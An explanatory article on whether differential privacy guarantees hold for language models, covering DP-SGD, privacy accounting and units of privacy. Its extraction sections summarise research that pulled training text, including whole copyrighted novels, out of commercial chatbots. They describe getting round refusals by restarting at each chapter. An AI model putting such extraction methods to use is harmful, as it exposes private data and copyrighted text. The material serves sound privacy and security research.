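# Whether formal privacy guarantees hold for deployed large language models

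## What differential privacy promises and how a language model is trained to meet it

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of randomized algorithms that limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on any one piece of its input data. A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In this case, the algorithm is the training procedure, the data is the collection, and the output is the finished model. A differentially private training procedure is almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not the collection includes one particular piece of text. This is attractive because language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and those passages can include a person's address or medical history.

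Differential privacy comes from statistics, where hospitals and census offices want to publish totals without exposing the people behind them. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), a standard textbook, describes how older precautions failed. Researchers re-identified Netflix subscribers in viewing records that had been stripped of names by matching the records with a public film database. Publishing only totals can also expose people. If someone asks how many people in a medical database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it, the difference between the two answers reveals whether X carries it.

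In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed that the data holder add random noise to the answer to a question about the data. The noise is proportional to the question's sensitivity, which is the most that any single row could change the true answer. They called the resulting guarantee epsilon-indistinguishability. With one later addition, it is what researchers now call differential privacy.

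### The definition

Take a randomized algorithm M and two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one unit of privacy (for a language model, a token sequence, a document or everything from one person). M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probability that the output falls in S when the algorithm runs on D can be at most e^ε times the same probability for D′, plus δ, where e is about 2.718. S can be any set of outputs, such as all models that complete a certain sentence with a certain person's phone number, so nobody has to foresee which outcome would be harmful. Either dataset can be D, so the limit applies in both directions. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, and the definition contains no assumption about what the data look like or what an attacker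 already knows.

Epsilon (ε) appears in an exponent, so its effect is easy to misjudge. An epsilon of 0.1 lets a probability grow by a factor of about 1.1. At an epsilon of 2, the factor is 7.4, and at 8 it is nearly 3,000.

Dwork and Roth illustrate epsilon with a survey about illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. A guilty person then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Every "yes" is deniable, but the researcher can estimate the share of guilty people from the total number of "yes" answers.

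Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues added delta (δ) later, in *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), to cover noise from the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Far out in the tails of that distribution, the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds any fixed factor, and delta allows for those rare outcomes. Delta has to be tiny. An algorithm that picks one record at random out of N and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/N, although somebody loses all privacy every time it runs. Dwork and Roth therefore call values of delta around 1/N "very dangerous".

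### The same limit as a test

There is a second way to state the guarantee, and for anyone checking a real model it is the more useful one. Suppose an attacker receives the finished model and has to say whether a given item was in the training data. The true positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when the item was there, and the false positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when it was not. Now let S in the definition be the set of all models to which this attacker would respond with "yes". The inequality becomes

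true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, the true positive rate can be at most about 7.4 times the false positive rate. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of absent items can therefore correctly flag at most about 7.4% of present ones.

At high false positive rates, this inequality sets no limit because its right side exceeds 100%. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) also gives a mirror-image inequality, which requires the false positive rate plus e^ε times the rate of missed items to be at least 1 − δ. At an epsilon of 2 and a false positive rate of 20%, this second inequality keeps the true positive rate below about 89%. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves that these constraints on the two kinds of error are equivalent to the original definition, so a test that reliably beats either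 limit refutes the claimed epsilon.

The limit holds against every attacker, even one who has unlimited computing power, holds the model's parameters, knows the full training method and controls all the training data except the item in question.

### Using private data twice, and using a private output forever

Two further properties make the definition practical for something as complicated as training a neural network.

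Under composition, when several differentially private algorithms run on the same data, "the epsilons and the deltas add up", as Dwork and Roth put it. Two releases with an epsilon of 1 each have a joint epsilon of at most 2. *Our Data, Ourselves* states the same result for T successive uses, which have a total privacy loss of at most T times epsilon and T times delta, even when each question depends on earlier answers. People in the field therefore speak of a privacy budget, which each use of the data draws down.

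The other property is immunity to post-processing, which means that nothing done with a private output alone can weaken the guarantee. To prove this, suppose the output is fed into a further procedure f, and let S be any set of results of f. The definition's inequality holds for every set of outputs, including the set that f maps into S, so it also holds for S. A company can therefore compress a privately trained language model, publish its parameters and let strangers query it a billion times without weakening the guarantee, as long as nobody uses the training text again. Training a second model on the same text does use it again, so the second model's epsilon is added to the first.

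Here is what the two properties give to a person whose data are in the collection. Say that one training sequence, and no other, contains a nine-digit number, and that a model which never saw the sequence would print this number in reply to some question about once in a billion tries. Under a limit with epsilon 2, the chance for a model that did see it is at most about 7.4 in a billion plus delta. (If delta is itself one in a million, the guarantee for this number is not worth much.)

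### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presented DP-SGD, an algorithm that limits the influence of each example during training. It refined earlier proposals and is still the standard method. Training a model in the ordinary way and adding noise to its parameters at the end fails because nobody has a useful bound on how much the final parameters of a neural network depend on one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

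At each step of ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter. Each number shows how much, and in which direction, the prediction error would change if that parameter were increased slightly. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. DP-SGD changes each step as follows.

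1. **Sample a batch.** The program includes each training example independently with the same small probability, a procedure known as Poisson subsampling. An attacker cannot know which steps used a given example, and this uncertainty itself lowers the privacy cost of the step.
2. **Compute a gradient for each example.** Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch. DP-SGD needs every example's gradient separately, which takes extra computation and memory.
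3. **Clip.** If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program scales it down to length C. With C set to 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. From here on, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C.
4. **Sum** the clipped gradients.
5. **Add Gaussian noise** to every number in the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a constant, the noise multiplier. This is the 2006 recipe again, with clipping as the way to force a known sensitivity on a quantity that has none by nature.
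6. **Update.** The program divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with DP-SGD from the first step. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), a noise multiplier of 0.61 and a run of 100,000 steps. The noise on each number was thus of the same order as the most that one sequence could contribute, while whatever half a million sequences had in common added up to more than the noise. This is why private training favours huge batches. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, advise training a much smaller model on much larger batches than one would use without privacy.

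### What the privacy accountant does

Each of those 100,000 steps uses the training text again, which reduces privacy. For a given output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under one dataset and its probability under the neighbouring one. This loss varies with the noise and is sometimes large, more often small, and sometimes negative. Adding the epsilons of all steps would give an enormous total, because it would count the worst outcome at every step.

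A privacy accountant is software that tracks this whole distribution. At each step, Abadi and colleagues' accountant computes upper limits on the moments of the privacy loss, which are averages that give increasing weight to its extreme values. The logarithms of these limits add exactly across steps. After the last step, the accountant converts the totals into an epsilon for a chosen delta.

Abadi and colleagues obtained an epsilon of 1.26 for a run of 10,000 steps that samples 1% of the data each time, with a noise multiplier of 4 and a delta of one in 100,000. The best general theorem available before gave 9.34 for the same run. The newer proof shows that an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 3.5% of the items, while the older one only limits the attacker to 99.99%. The noise is the same in both cases, so a stated epsilon depends on the proof as well as on the training.

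Privacy accountants have improved since, and their bounds now have little slack in the worst case. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best current accountants give bounds close to the leakage auditors measure when they can choose the entire training dataset, however unusual.

The accountant calculates epsilon from the sampling probability, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and delta. It does not use the model or the text. If the real run departed from those settings, the accountant still outputs an epsilon, but the value is wrong. Such departures can be innocent. For efficiency, Abadi and colleagues shuffled their examples and split them into groups, although their analysis assumed independent sampling.

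### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Three terms describe what can go wrong without such a limit, and writers often use them as if they were interchangeable.

A model has memorized a training sequence if it assigns that sequence an unusually high probability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the only fair comparison is with similar text the model never saw, because a capable model can also complete predictable sentences it hasn't memorized. They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases when the passage was in its training data, and in 1.8% of cases for matched passages that were not. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary predictability.

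Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to output memorized text. Researchers usually test for it by prompting the model with the beginning of a training passage and checking whether the continuation matches. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), following earlier work, calls this discoverable memorization and reserves "extractable" for text that at least one prompt can produce. Cooper and colleagues would also require that the text come out with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. By their measure, a model can memorize text that is too improbable for anyone to obtain by sampling. For one book and Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage with a probability as low as 10^-27 counts as memorized.

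Membership inference is the attack that aims to learn the least, since the attacker only guesses whether an item was in the training data and need not recover any of its text. Successful extraction shows memorization, and memorization shows membership, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains, but membership does not imply memorization, and memorization does not imply that extraction will succeed. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports an experiment meant to show that vulnerability to membership inference and risk of extraction can differ. For one sample, an attacker would need more than 230,000 extraction attempts for a 90% chance of success.

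The testing form of differential privacy limits membership inference, the least demanding of these aims. This is its strength, because anyone who could reliably extract a rare record from a model would also have an excellent test of whether that record was in the training data. Limiting membership inference therefore limits extraction too. In practice, though, reliable membership inference against large language models is very hard even with the strongest attacks, while extracting some text is comparatively easy. A failed membership attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will not leak its training data.

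### What the guarantee does not promise

Dwork and Roth's standard example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that Mr X smokes may now raise his premiums. The study has harmed him without violating differential privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion whether or not he took part. The guarantee concerns the difference that one unit of data makes. Dwork and Roth write that it "does not promise unconditional freedom from harm", and it cannot make information secret if it was not secret already.

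A language model trained with differential privacy may still say true things about a person, either because it can infer them from general patterns or because many texts report them. It may also repeat, word for word, a passage that many sources contain. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma, whose limit applies to single sequences, has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can in general supply a fact that many sequences mention. This is possible because a limit for one unit weakens with every further unit that carries the same information.

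### Three gaps between a guarantee and a model

People who say a privacy guarantee "does not hold up" may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The proved limit on an attacker's success may be higher than any attacker can reach. Part of the gap comes from how researchers report their results. Gomez and colleagues examined a private training run for an image classifier. Its single published pair of epsilon and delta allows for an attack with 99.95% true positives at 10% false positives, while the full analysis of the same run allows at most 61%. Gomez and colleagues also warn against comparing epsilons at different deltas, because an epsilon of 8 with a delta of one in a billion can be more private in every respect than an epsilon of 6 with a delta of one in 100,000. The rest of the gap comes from assuming the worst case, since real training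 text is not bizarre and real attackers do not control nearly all of it. The gap means that a model may be more private than the limit guarantees, but also that when known attacks fail against a model with a large epsilon, a better attack may still succeed within the limit.

A system may also fail to meet its stated limit, usually because of a programming error, such as a wrong sensitivity or noise on the wrong scale. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy, including Opacus, which many researchers use for DP-SGD, and found 13 violations that affected the theoretical guarantees. Outsiders can prove this sort of failure by testing the model. If a model comes with an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, and a test with 1% false positives reliably identifies 20% of the training items, the claim is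 wrong. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official guidance on judging such claims.

A differential privacy guarantee may hold exactly as stated and still protect less than people expect. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi gave VaultGemma the openings of passages that occur at least five times in a large public text collection, and it completed 7.6% of them exactly. Google had detected no memorization in a broad sample of the training data. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Only a guarantee for a larger unit, or removing repeated text before training, could change the 7.6%; debugging or a tighter proof would not.

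## How much training text comes out of models that carry no guarantee

Nearly all deployed language models carry no privacy guarantee, so researchers have to measure how much training text can be extracted from them. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The estimates vary partly because models and texts differ and partly because researchers count differently. For one model and one set of emails, two reasonable ways of counting give 1.3% and 9%.

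### The standard test

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and lets it write 50 more. If these exactly match the document's next 50 tokens (the suffix), the sequence counts as extracted. The model normally uses greedy decoding, outputting the most probable token at every step, so a given prefix always leads to the same continuation. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models.

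*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the field's minimum length for a match, because an accidental match becomes much less likely with every added word. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, reports that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 37 of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data (0.74%) by this test.

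The yes-or-no result can miss a passage that is quite likely to leak. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an older open model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable. The rest of the continuation then diverged, so the standard test would class the passage as not extractable. But many deployed models sample, picking each token at random according to its probability. When Pythia 12B sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

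Hayes and colleagues therefore count attempts. If a single attempt produces the suffix with probability q, then n attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. To reach a chosen probability p, an attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

attempts. With q at 16.2%, the suffix appears after about six attempts on average, and 13 attempts give a chance of about 90%. Nobody has to run the attempts to find this out, because multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the suffix's tokens gives q directly.

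Hayes and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 excerpts from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the excerpts, and the share rose to 9.04% with no limit on attempts. For Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Counting attempts can also lower the estimate. With fewer than ten attempts per excerpt, almost none came out with near certainty. Which figure matters depends on the text. An attacker can check a phone or card number by other means, so one correct answer among many wrong ones may be enough.

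Exact matching causes another undercount, since a copy with one changed word reveals nearly as much as a perfect one. The near-verbatim test accepts any continuation that differs from the suffix by no more than a fixed number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example in which Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Three almost identical continuations had probabilities of 14.8%, 14.3% and 6.7%, and only the second was exact. The model therefore produces the exact passage about once in seven attempts, and a recognizable copy more than once in three. They also found that, for 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences, OLMo 2 32B had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing the sequence exactly. Counting near copies raised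 the share to 2.57%.

### From GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could recover individual training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Such early work extracted hundreds of exact training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

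Chatbots reproduce much less training text on the standard test because their developers train them to hold a conversation. They tend not to continue a fragment of text from where it breaks off, even when they have memorized the rest. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues nevertheless obtained exact training text from ChatGPT. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a passage in a large collection of similar text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the longest match was slightly more than 4,000 characters.

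Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether they could extract whole books from four commercial systems. They tried thirteen books, eleven of which were under copyright in the United States, and mostly chose ones that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized. In the main experiments, they gave each system only a short piece of text from the start of a book. They counted a generated passage only if it matched at least 100 words of the book almost exactly and in order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

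| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

They also recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For most other combinations of book and system they recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from any system for one of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four systems had been trained, and recovered none of it.

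The table's figures don't rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and they recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter. Its 4.0% (still about 3,200 words) therefore reflects when the system refused more than how much of the book it had memorized. The choice of books also raises the figures, because famous novels are widely copied and quoted online, while a private letter may occur in the training data only once.

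### What raises memorization

Repetition makes a model much more likely to reproduce a passage, because each copy produces another gradient that makes the same tokens more probable. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers repeated more often in Pythia's training data were easier to extract. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that many of the documents OLMo-2-1B could complete word for word were software licences and other boilerplate, which recur across the web almost unchanged.

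Larger models memorize more of the same data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models of different sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The smallest model, with about 350 million parameters, did so for 76,648 documents, and the largest, with 2.8 billion, did so for 175,813. The Pythia results on the Enron emails follow the same pattern.

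A longer prefix also makes extraction easier, because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* lists context length, along with repetition and model size, as a significant influence. Researchers have used prefixes from 25 to 500 tokens, so extraction rates from different studies are often not comparable. Each rate also applies only to an attacker who already has that much of the text. An attacker who knows only a patient's name has much less to start with than one who holds the first page of the medical file and wants the second.

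### Completing text the model never saw

All these tests treat a correct completion as a sign of memorization. Liu and colleagues checked this assumption by deleting the completed passages from the training data and training new models from scratch on the rest. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new models completed about 1%.

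Liu and colleagues found two explanations. They searched the original training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found a close variant of each, with small differences that let it past the filter. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They conclude that a model's ability to complete a text does not prove that the text was in its training data, at least if "in" means sharing a run of tokens with the data.

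Cooper and colleagues reply that a model that has seen a near-duplicate has effectively seen the text. This seems right for privacy, since someone whose letter leaks is no better off because the model learned it from a copy with different punctuation. However, predictable text is a source of error, and so is text supplied by the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues asked the conversational version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages, it repeated training passages and unseen ones equally often. Such repetition is obviously not extraction, but less obvious help from the prompt can inflate a result in the same way.

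A current dispute shows how much these errors could matter. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that three commercial models, after further training, reproduced up to 85–90% of certain copyrighted books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, and that the prompts may have supplied some of the wording. In the paper's breakdown of its main experiments, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues estimated how many matches would arise by chance by comparing the books with unrelated ones. Cooper wants a stricter control that repeats the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Nobody disputes the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, but the claim to have recovered most of a book remains unproven.

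### Measuring against unseen text

Cooper and colleagues use a control set to test for memorization with a stated error rate. For OLMo 2 32B, they matched the 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the model's training data end. Each passage's score is the probability that the model assigns to its suffix after its prefix. The tester chooses an acceptable false positive rate α and takes the K-th highest score among the N unseen passages as the threshold, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. A training passage counts as memorized only if it scores above that threshold. With 5,000 unseen passages and an α of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If the two sets are comparable, an unseen passage will score above the threshold at most about once in a thousand times.

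This comparison reverses the ranking of short and long matches. In the greedy test, OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token suffixes about ten times as often as 50-token ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of passages it had memorized was 1.06% for ten-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones, after subtracting that rate. Short suffixes are so predictable that a training passage has to score extremely high to be distinguished from text the model wasn't trained on.

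Models rarely reproduce 50 tokens, the standard test length, by coincidence. The greedy test flagged only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. Hayes and colleagues had found similar results with Pythia 2.8B. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of unseen emails had a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 4.4% of training emails. Results from the standard test are therefore more reliable than results based on a few matching words.

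The accuracy of the error rate depends on how closely the two sets match, and it is hard to find control text that the model hasn't seen. For *The Hunger Games*, Cooper and colleagues used a newer novel from the same series, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They had to remove such quotations before setting a threshold.

A model can memorize much more text than anyone could obtain by sampling from it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Even with 100,000 attempts at each passage, an attacker could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the book word for word. The smaller figure may matter most for leaks through a chatbot, but the larger one matters once the model's parameters are public, because someone may later find a better method than repeated sampling.

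A passage that an extraction test does not recover may still be in the model, since a different prompt might bring it out, as happened with GPT-4.1. Extraction tests can therefore prove that a model leaks training text, but they cannot set an upper limit on how much.

### Deduplication, filters and output blocking

Developers can reduce leakage without differential privacy, for example through deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorization. The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues indicates that deduplication has limits. They deleted every exact copy of a passage, whereas ordinary deduplication keeps one, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Near-duplicates are difficult to catch because they can differ in so many small ways.

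The strictest filter reduced the figure to about 1%, but Liu and colleagues knew which passages to remove because they had already trained a model on the full data and identified what it had memorized. A developer who filters personal details before training has no such list and has to rely on rules that detect details such as an address or a diagnosis. Any details the rules miss go into training, and nothing limits how strongly they affect the model.

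Other defences leave memorized text in the model and try to keep it out of the output. A filter, for example, can block any output that exactly matches the training data. Ippolito and colleagues warned in a 2022 paper that this gives "a false sense of privacy", since near copies get through. For the *Gatsby* passage, the filter would block the exact version, which has a probability of 14.3%, but miss the two near copies, which have a combined probability of about 21.5%.

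Commercial systems use more elaborate safeguards, with mixed results. In early runs by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers still recovered three-quarters of a novel from it. They informed the four companies in September 2025, and 90 days later their procedure still worked on some of the systems. GPT-4.1's refusals were more effective and blocked most of the text in the main experiments. Refusals can make extraction slower and more expensive, which gives some protection against casual users.

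Training a model to behave as an assistant also suppresses memorized text without removing it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. The original version reproduced up to 92% of a book, the assistant version between 10.5% and 24.5%, and a version with some further training on other books between 49.7% and 80.3%. Their measure counts five-word matches, which inflates all these figures, but that cannot easily explain why the share of reproduced text fell and then rose again.

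Each of these defences has been checked only with tests that people have already thought of. To prove a limit on how much training text a model can reveal, a developer would need an argument that covers every prompt and every later change to the model, including changes by people who hold its parameters. Output filters can't provide that proof because they leave the parameters unchanged. Deduplication changes the parameters but doesn't bound the influence of the remaining text. DP-SGD bounds the influence of training text at every step, whatever the text says, but only for the unit of privacy the developer has chosen.

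## What the guarantee protects: one sequence, one document or one person

An epsilon limits what a model can reveal about one unit of privacy, so the number means little unless the reader knows the unit. Google once gave researchers data on how people move around cities, with an epsilon of 0.66 and a delta of 2.1 × 10^-29. Those numbers suggest very strong protection, but the privacy blogger Ted notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that the unit was only the fact of whether a given user travelled from one area of about 1.3 square kilometres to another during one week. A commuter adds at least two such facts every week. The original paper did not state the unit, so readers could assume it was a whole user. The authors published a clarification after other researchers pointed this out. *DPolicy* (2025), a paper on managing many private releases together, cites the case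 as an example of a false sense of privacy.

Readers can find the unit a claim protects in its definition of neighbouring datasets, because the unit is whatever differs between the two datasets. If there is no definition, they can usually infer the unit from the training method. DP-SGD protects whatever it clips, so a program that clips the gradient of each sequence, as VaultGemma's did, gives a guarantee for one sequence. Developers have a reason to choose narrow units because, as *DPolicy* points out, these allow smaller privacy parameters, though the guarantee is often harder to interpret.

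Some units also include a period of time. Ted compares an epsilon of 0.2 for one user's data from one day with an epsilon of 3 for one user's data from one month. The daily guarantee is better for hiding what happened on a particular day, but it adds up to an epsilon of 6 over 30 days, so the monthly guarantee is better for hiding a whole month. "User" can also mean a device, an account or a household, and a person with two accounts may get weaker protection than the stated epsilon. Sometimes the unit is missing. Microsoft gave an epsilon of 4 for a feature that suggests replies to messages, and only a separate company post suggests that this covers each user's data over six months.

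### One phone number in 20 documents

Suppose someone's phone number appears once in each of 20 training documents, all from that person's own account. If the unit is a sequence, the phone number will usually be in 20 units. It is also in 20 units if the unit is a document, although a document guarantee would help if one long document repeated the number on every page. If the unit is everything from one person, the number is in a single unit, and the stated epsilon applies to all 20 occurrences together.

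A guarantee for one unit still gives some protection to 20 of them, known as group privacy. To see how much, imagine removing the documents one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε plus δ, and the factors multiply the deltas as well as each other. After k removals, the limit is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ

The last of the k terms in the brackets is the largest, so their sum is at most k times that term. An algorithm that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one unit is therefore (kε, k e^((k−1)ε) δ)-differentially private for k units.

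The table applies this to an epsilon of 1. Its last column omits delta for simplicity and assumes, as in the earlier example, that a model trained without the documents would print the number once in a billion tries.

| Units containing the number | Epsilon for all of them together | Delta is multiplied by | Highest chance of printing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 in a billion |
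| 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 in a billion |
| 5 | 5 | 273 | 148 in a billion |
| 20 | 20 | 3.6 billion | 49% |

For 20 documents, very little of the guarantee is left, and delta weakens it further. A delta that starts at one in a million becomes about 3,570 under the formula, which limits nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Delta would have to start below about 3 in ten billion to be of any use.

This doesn't mean that the model will print the number. The formula has to hold for every differentially private algorithm, and researchers can often prove a tighter limit for a particular one. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved one for DP-SGD in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. If each example has a 1% chance of being included in a batch, the batch will rarely contain more than one of a person's 20 examples. Their accountant uses the distribution of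 the number of a person's examples in a batch instead of a rule that fits any algorithm. In a comparison over 2,000 steps, with delta at one in a million and up to ten examples per person, epsilon grew almost in proportion to the number of examples under their accountant and exponentially under the generic method. They also proved that their limit is the tightest possible in the worst case.

Even with the better accountant, a guarantee for single examples gives less protection to people who contribute more text. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that try to determine whether a person's data was used in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised collection. The attacker needs only a few samples of the person's writing, which need not be the ones used in training. People who had contributed a lot of text were among the most vulnerable.

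### Adding, removing, replacing or blanking out

Two claims with the same unit and epsilon can still differ, because neighbouring datasets can be defined in more than one way. Under the add-or-remove relation, one dataset contains a unit that the other lacks. Under the replace relation, both contain the same number of units but differ in the content of one. Under the zero-out relation, an empty entry takes the unit's place, which in practice is equivalent to add-or-remove.

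In DP-SGD, removing an example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most the clipping limit C, but replacing it with one whose gradient points the opposite way can change the sum by 2C. The noise is the same in both cases. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so the group privacy formula applies with k = 2. An epsilon of 1 under the add-or-remove relation therefore guarantees only an epsilon of 2 under the replace relation, with a larger delta.

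Add-or-remove fits an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the training data, but often this is already known. For example, people may know that a clinic trained a model on all its patients' files, and the attacker wants to learn the diagnosis in one of them. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether the usual add-or-remove guarantee covers this case. They trained thousands of models, half with a certain record and half with a replacement, and measured how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. In the worst case they could construct, the leakage exceeded the epsilon calculated for add-or-remove and came close to the one calculated for replace.

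The leakage also exceeded the add-or-remove epsilon in some more realistic tests, where the researchers changed one record in the data used to fine-tune an image or text classifier. When they trained a small network from scratch, they had to manipulate gradients directly to exceed that epsilon, because changing a record wasn't enough. All these models were small classifiers, so the experiments don't show how much a large language model would leak. But the factor of two in the gradient sum applies to DP-SGD on any model.

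The add-or-remove epsilon never covered an attacker who already knows that the record is there, so no theorem has failed here. Most differential privacy libraries, including Opacus, calculate the add-or-remove figure, so a clinic that wants to protect diagnoses may publish an epsilon that is too low for that purpose. An epsilon can also look too high. The US Census Bureau used the replace relation for the 2020 census, and Ted warns that this inflates its figures compared with add-or-remove releases.

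### Secrets in other people's text

Removing everything a person wrote leaves whatever others wrote about that person. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue from this that no fixed unit matches what people regard as private. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and mentions the divorce to Charlie in a separate conversation. If a developer deletes only Alice's messages, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie.

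A single sentence is too small a unit for this secret, and so is everything that Alice wrote. Larger groups share secrets too. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing anything. The group privacy formula gives no useful limit for a secret spread over 300 people's messages, yet the number of people who knew about the material did not make it any less confidential. Brown and colleagues conclude that information can remain sensitive however many people share it. Deduplication may not help either, because the messages can refer to the same thing in different words.

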